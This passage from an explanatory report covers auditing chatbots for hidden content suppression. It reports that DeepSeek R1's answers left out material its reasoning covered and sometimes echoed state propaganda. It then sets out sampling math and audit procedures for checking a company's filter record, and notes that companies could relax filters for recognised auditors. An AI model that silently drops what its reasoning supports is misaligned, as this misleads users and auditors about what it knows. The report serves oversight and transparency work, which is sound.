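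In a second test, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have produced. They compared the wording of these replies with that of R1's actual answers, which tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and occasionally contained more language in line with state propaganda.

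The 11.1% is a rough measure. An answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords, which would make the figure too high, or repeat a keyword but leave out every important fact, which would make it too low. V3 comes from the same company as R1 and may have similar restrictions, so the second test could miss anything that both models avoid. The researchers used few comparison topics. They also asked about them without mentioning China, so the difference may partly reflect how the model treats any question about China.

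The method also requires access to the reasoning, which many companies hide or summarise. Even visible reasoning is text the model generates, and it may not show what caused the answer. An auditor with inside access could more reliably compare saved copies of the text from before and after a filter acts. When the suppression comes from training, there is no earlier text to compare, and the reasoning may be the best evidence available.

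### How many tests are enough

A test can find a suppression rule only if it includes something the rule affects. If a rule affects a share *p* of all pages and a tester picks *n* pages at random, the chance of missing the rule completely is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a rule affects one page in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 421 pages includes no affected page is 0.999⁴²¹, or about 66%. The table compares this with the chances for a sample of 3,121 and for broader and narrower rules.

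| Share of pages the rule affects | Chance of missing it with 421 pages | Chance of missing it with 3,121 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 73% |

The tester needs about 3,000 random pages to have a 95% chance of finding the rule that affects one page in 1,000. A block on one obscure person's name would affect a far smaller share of pages and would almost certainly not show up in either sample. Only the company's record, a tip or a deliberate search for names would reveal it.

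These figures don't apply directly to AI Watchman, whose 3,121 texts are not a random sample. Several texts cover each topic, so a rule against one topic may affect all of its texts or none. For such a rule, the real sample size is closer to 421, the number of topics. But the researchers chose subjects that people argue about, which makes political suppression easier to find than it would be among random pages.

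The formula also holds only if an affected page always produces a refusal. If the rule works only 30% of the time because the model's output varies, a single run of 3,121 pages would miss it 39% of the time. Testing each page five times would reduce that to about 7%. Repeating tests is therefore worthwhile when a model is inconsistent, but it doesn't help if the sample contains no affected page.

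### Comparing the tests with the record

An auditor should begin with the independent archive's dated copy of the company's record, so that the company cannot add a missing rule after learning the results. The auditor then tests the product with a random sample the company has not seen. The tests should come from ordinary accounts, because a company that recognised the auditor could relax its filters. They should also cover several languages, countries and versions of the product. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, a study of how chatbots handle elections, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) also treat languages and interfaces as separate things to audit.

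Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 random pages five times each and counts a page as refused if at least three of the five attempts fail. The result might look like this:

| What the auditor finds | Pages |
|---|---|
| Refused in the tests | 60 |
| Explained by a published rule | 41 |
| Refused because of length, and accepted when split into parts | 11 |
| Traced to training, with no specific rule | 5 |
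| Blocked by a filter entry missing from the record | 3 |

The auditor needs only the product and the public record for the first three rows. The auditor has to see the company's logs and filter lists to tell the last two apart, because a refusal looks much the same to an outsider whichever mechanism caused it. Without that access, the auditor could report eight unexplained refusals but could not say that the company had hidden anything.

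Three pages in 3,000 is 0.1%, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. The auditor does not need a precise rate to establish that the record is incomplete, since a single missing filter entry is enough.

The auditor should also start from the published rules and check whether the chatbot's behavior matches them. For each rule, the auditor should test some prompts that fall inside its stated breadth and others just outside. If a rule is supposed to withhold home addresses, the auditor might ask 50 questions about addresses and 50 about the same people's published books. If the chatbot refuses 12 of the questions about books, the rule is broader than described in its entry. If it answers all the questions about addresses, the rule may have expired or never worked.

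To check the company's totals, the auditor can send 1,000 requests that a published rule should block, note which ones the chatbot refuses, and look for those refusals in the log. If the chatbot refused all 1,000 but the log contains only 900, the company is undercounting that kind of block by about 10%. The auditor can run this test without seeing any other user's conversation.

Auditors need to be more cautious about changes over time. An auditor who checks 52 categories every two weeks makes 1,352 comparisons a year. If 5% of random fluctuations are large enough to raise an alarm, about 68 comparisons will look like policy changes even if the company has changed nothing. The auditor should therefore recheck any surprising result with fresh pages before asking the company about it.

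If the fresh pages confirm the change, the company should have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to identify the rule responsible or explain why there isn't one. The auditor should publish the result with the company's answer. If a secrecy law prevents the company from answering, the auditor can still test the same questions from inside and outside the country. Refusals that occur only inside the country would reveal a local restriction even if no one publishes the order, but they wouldn't show who demanded it.
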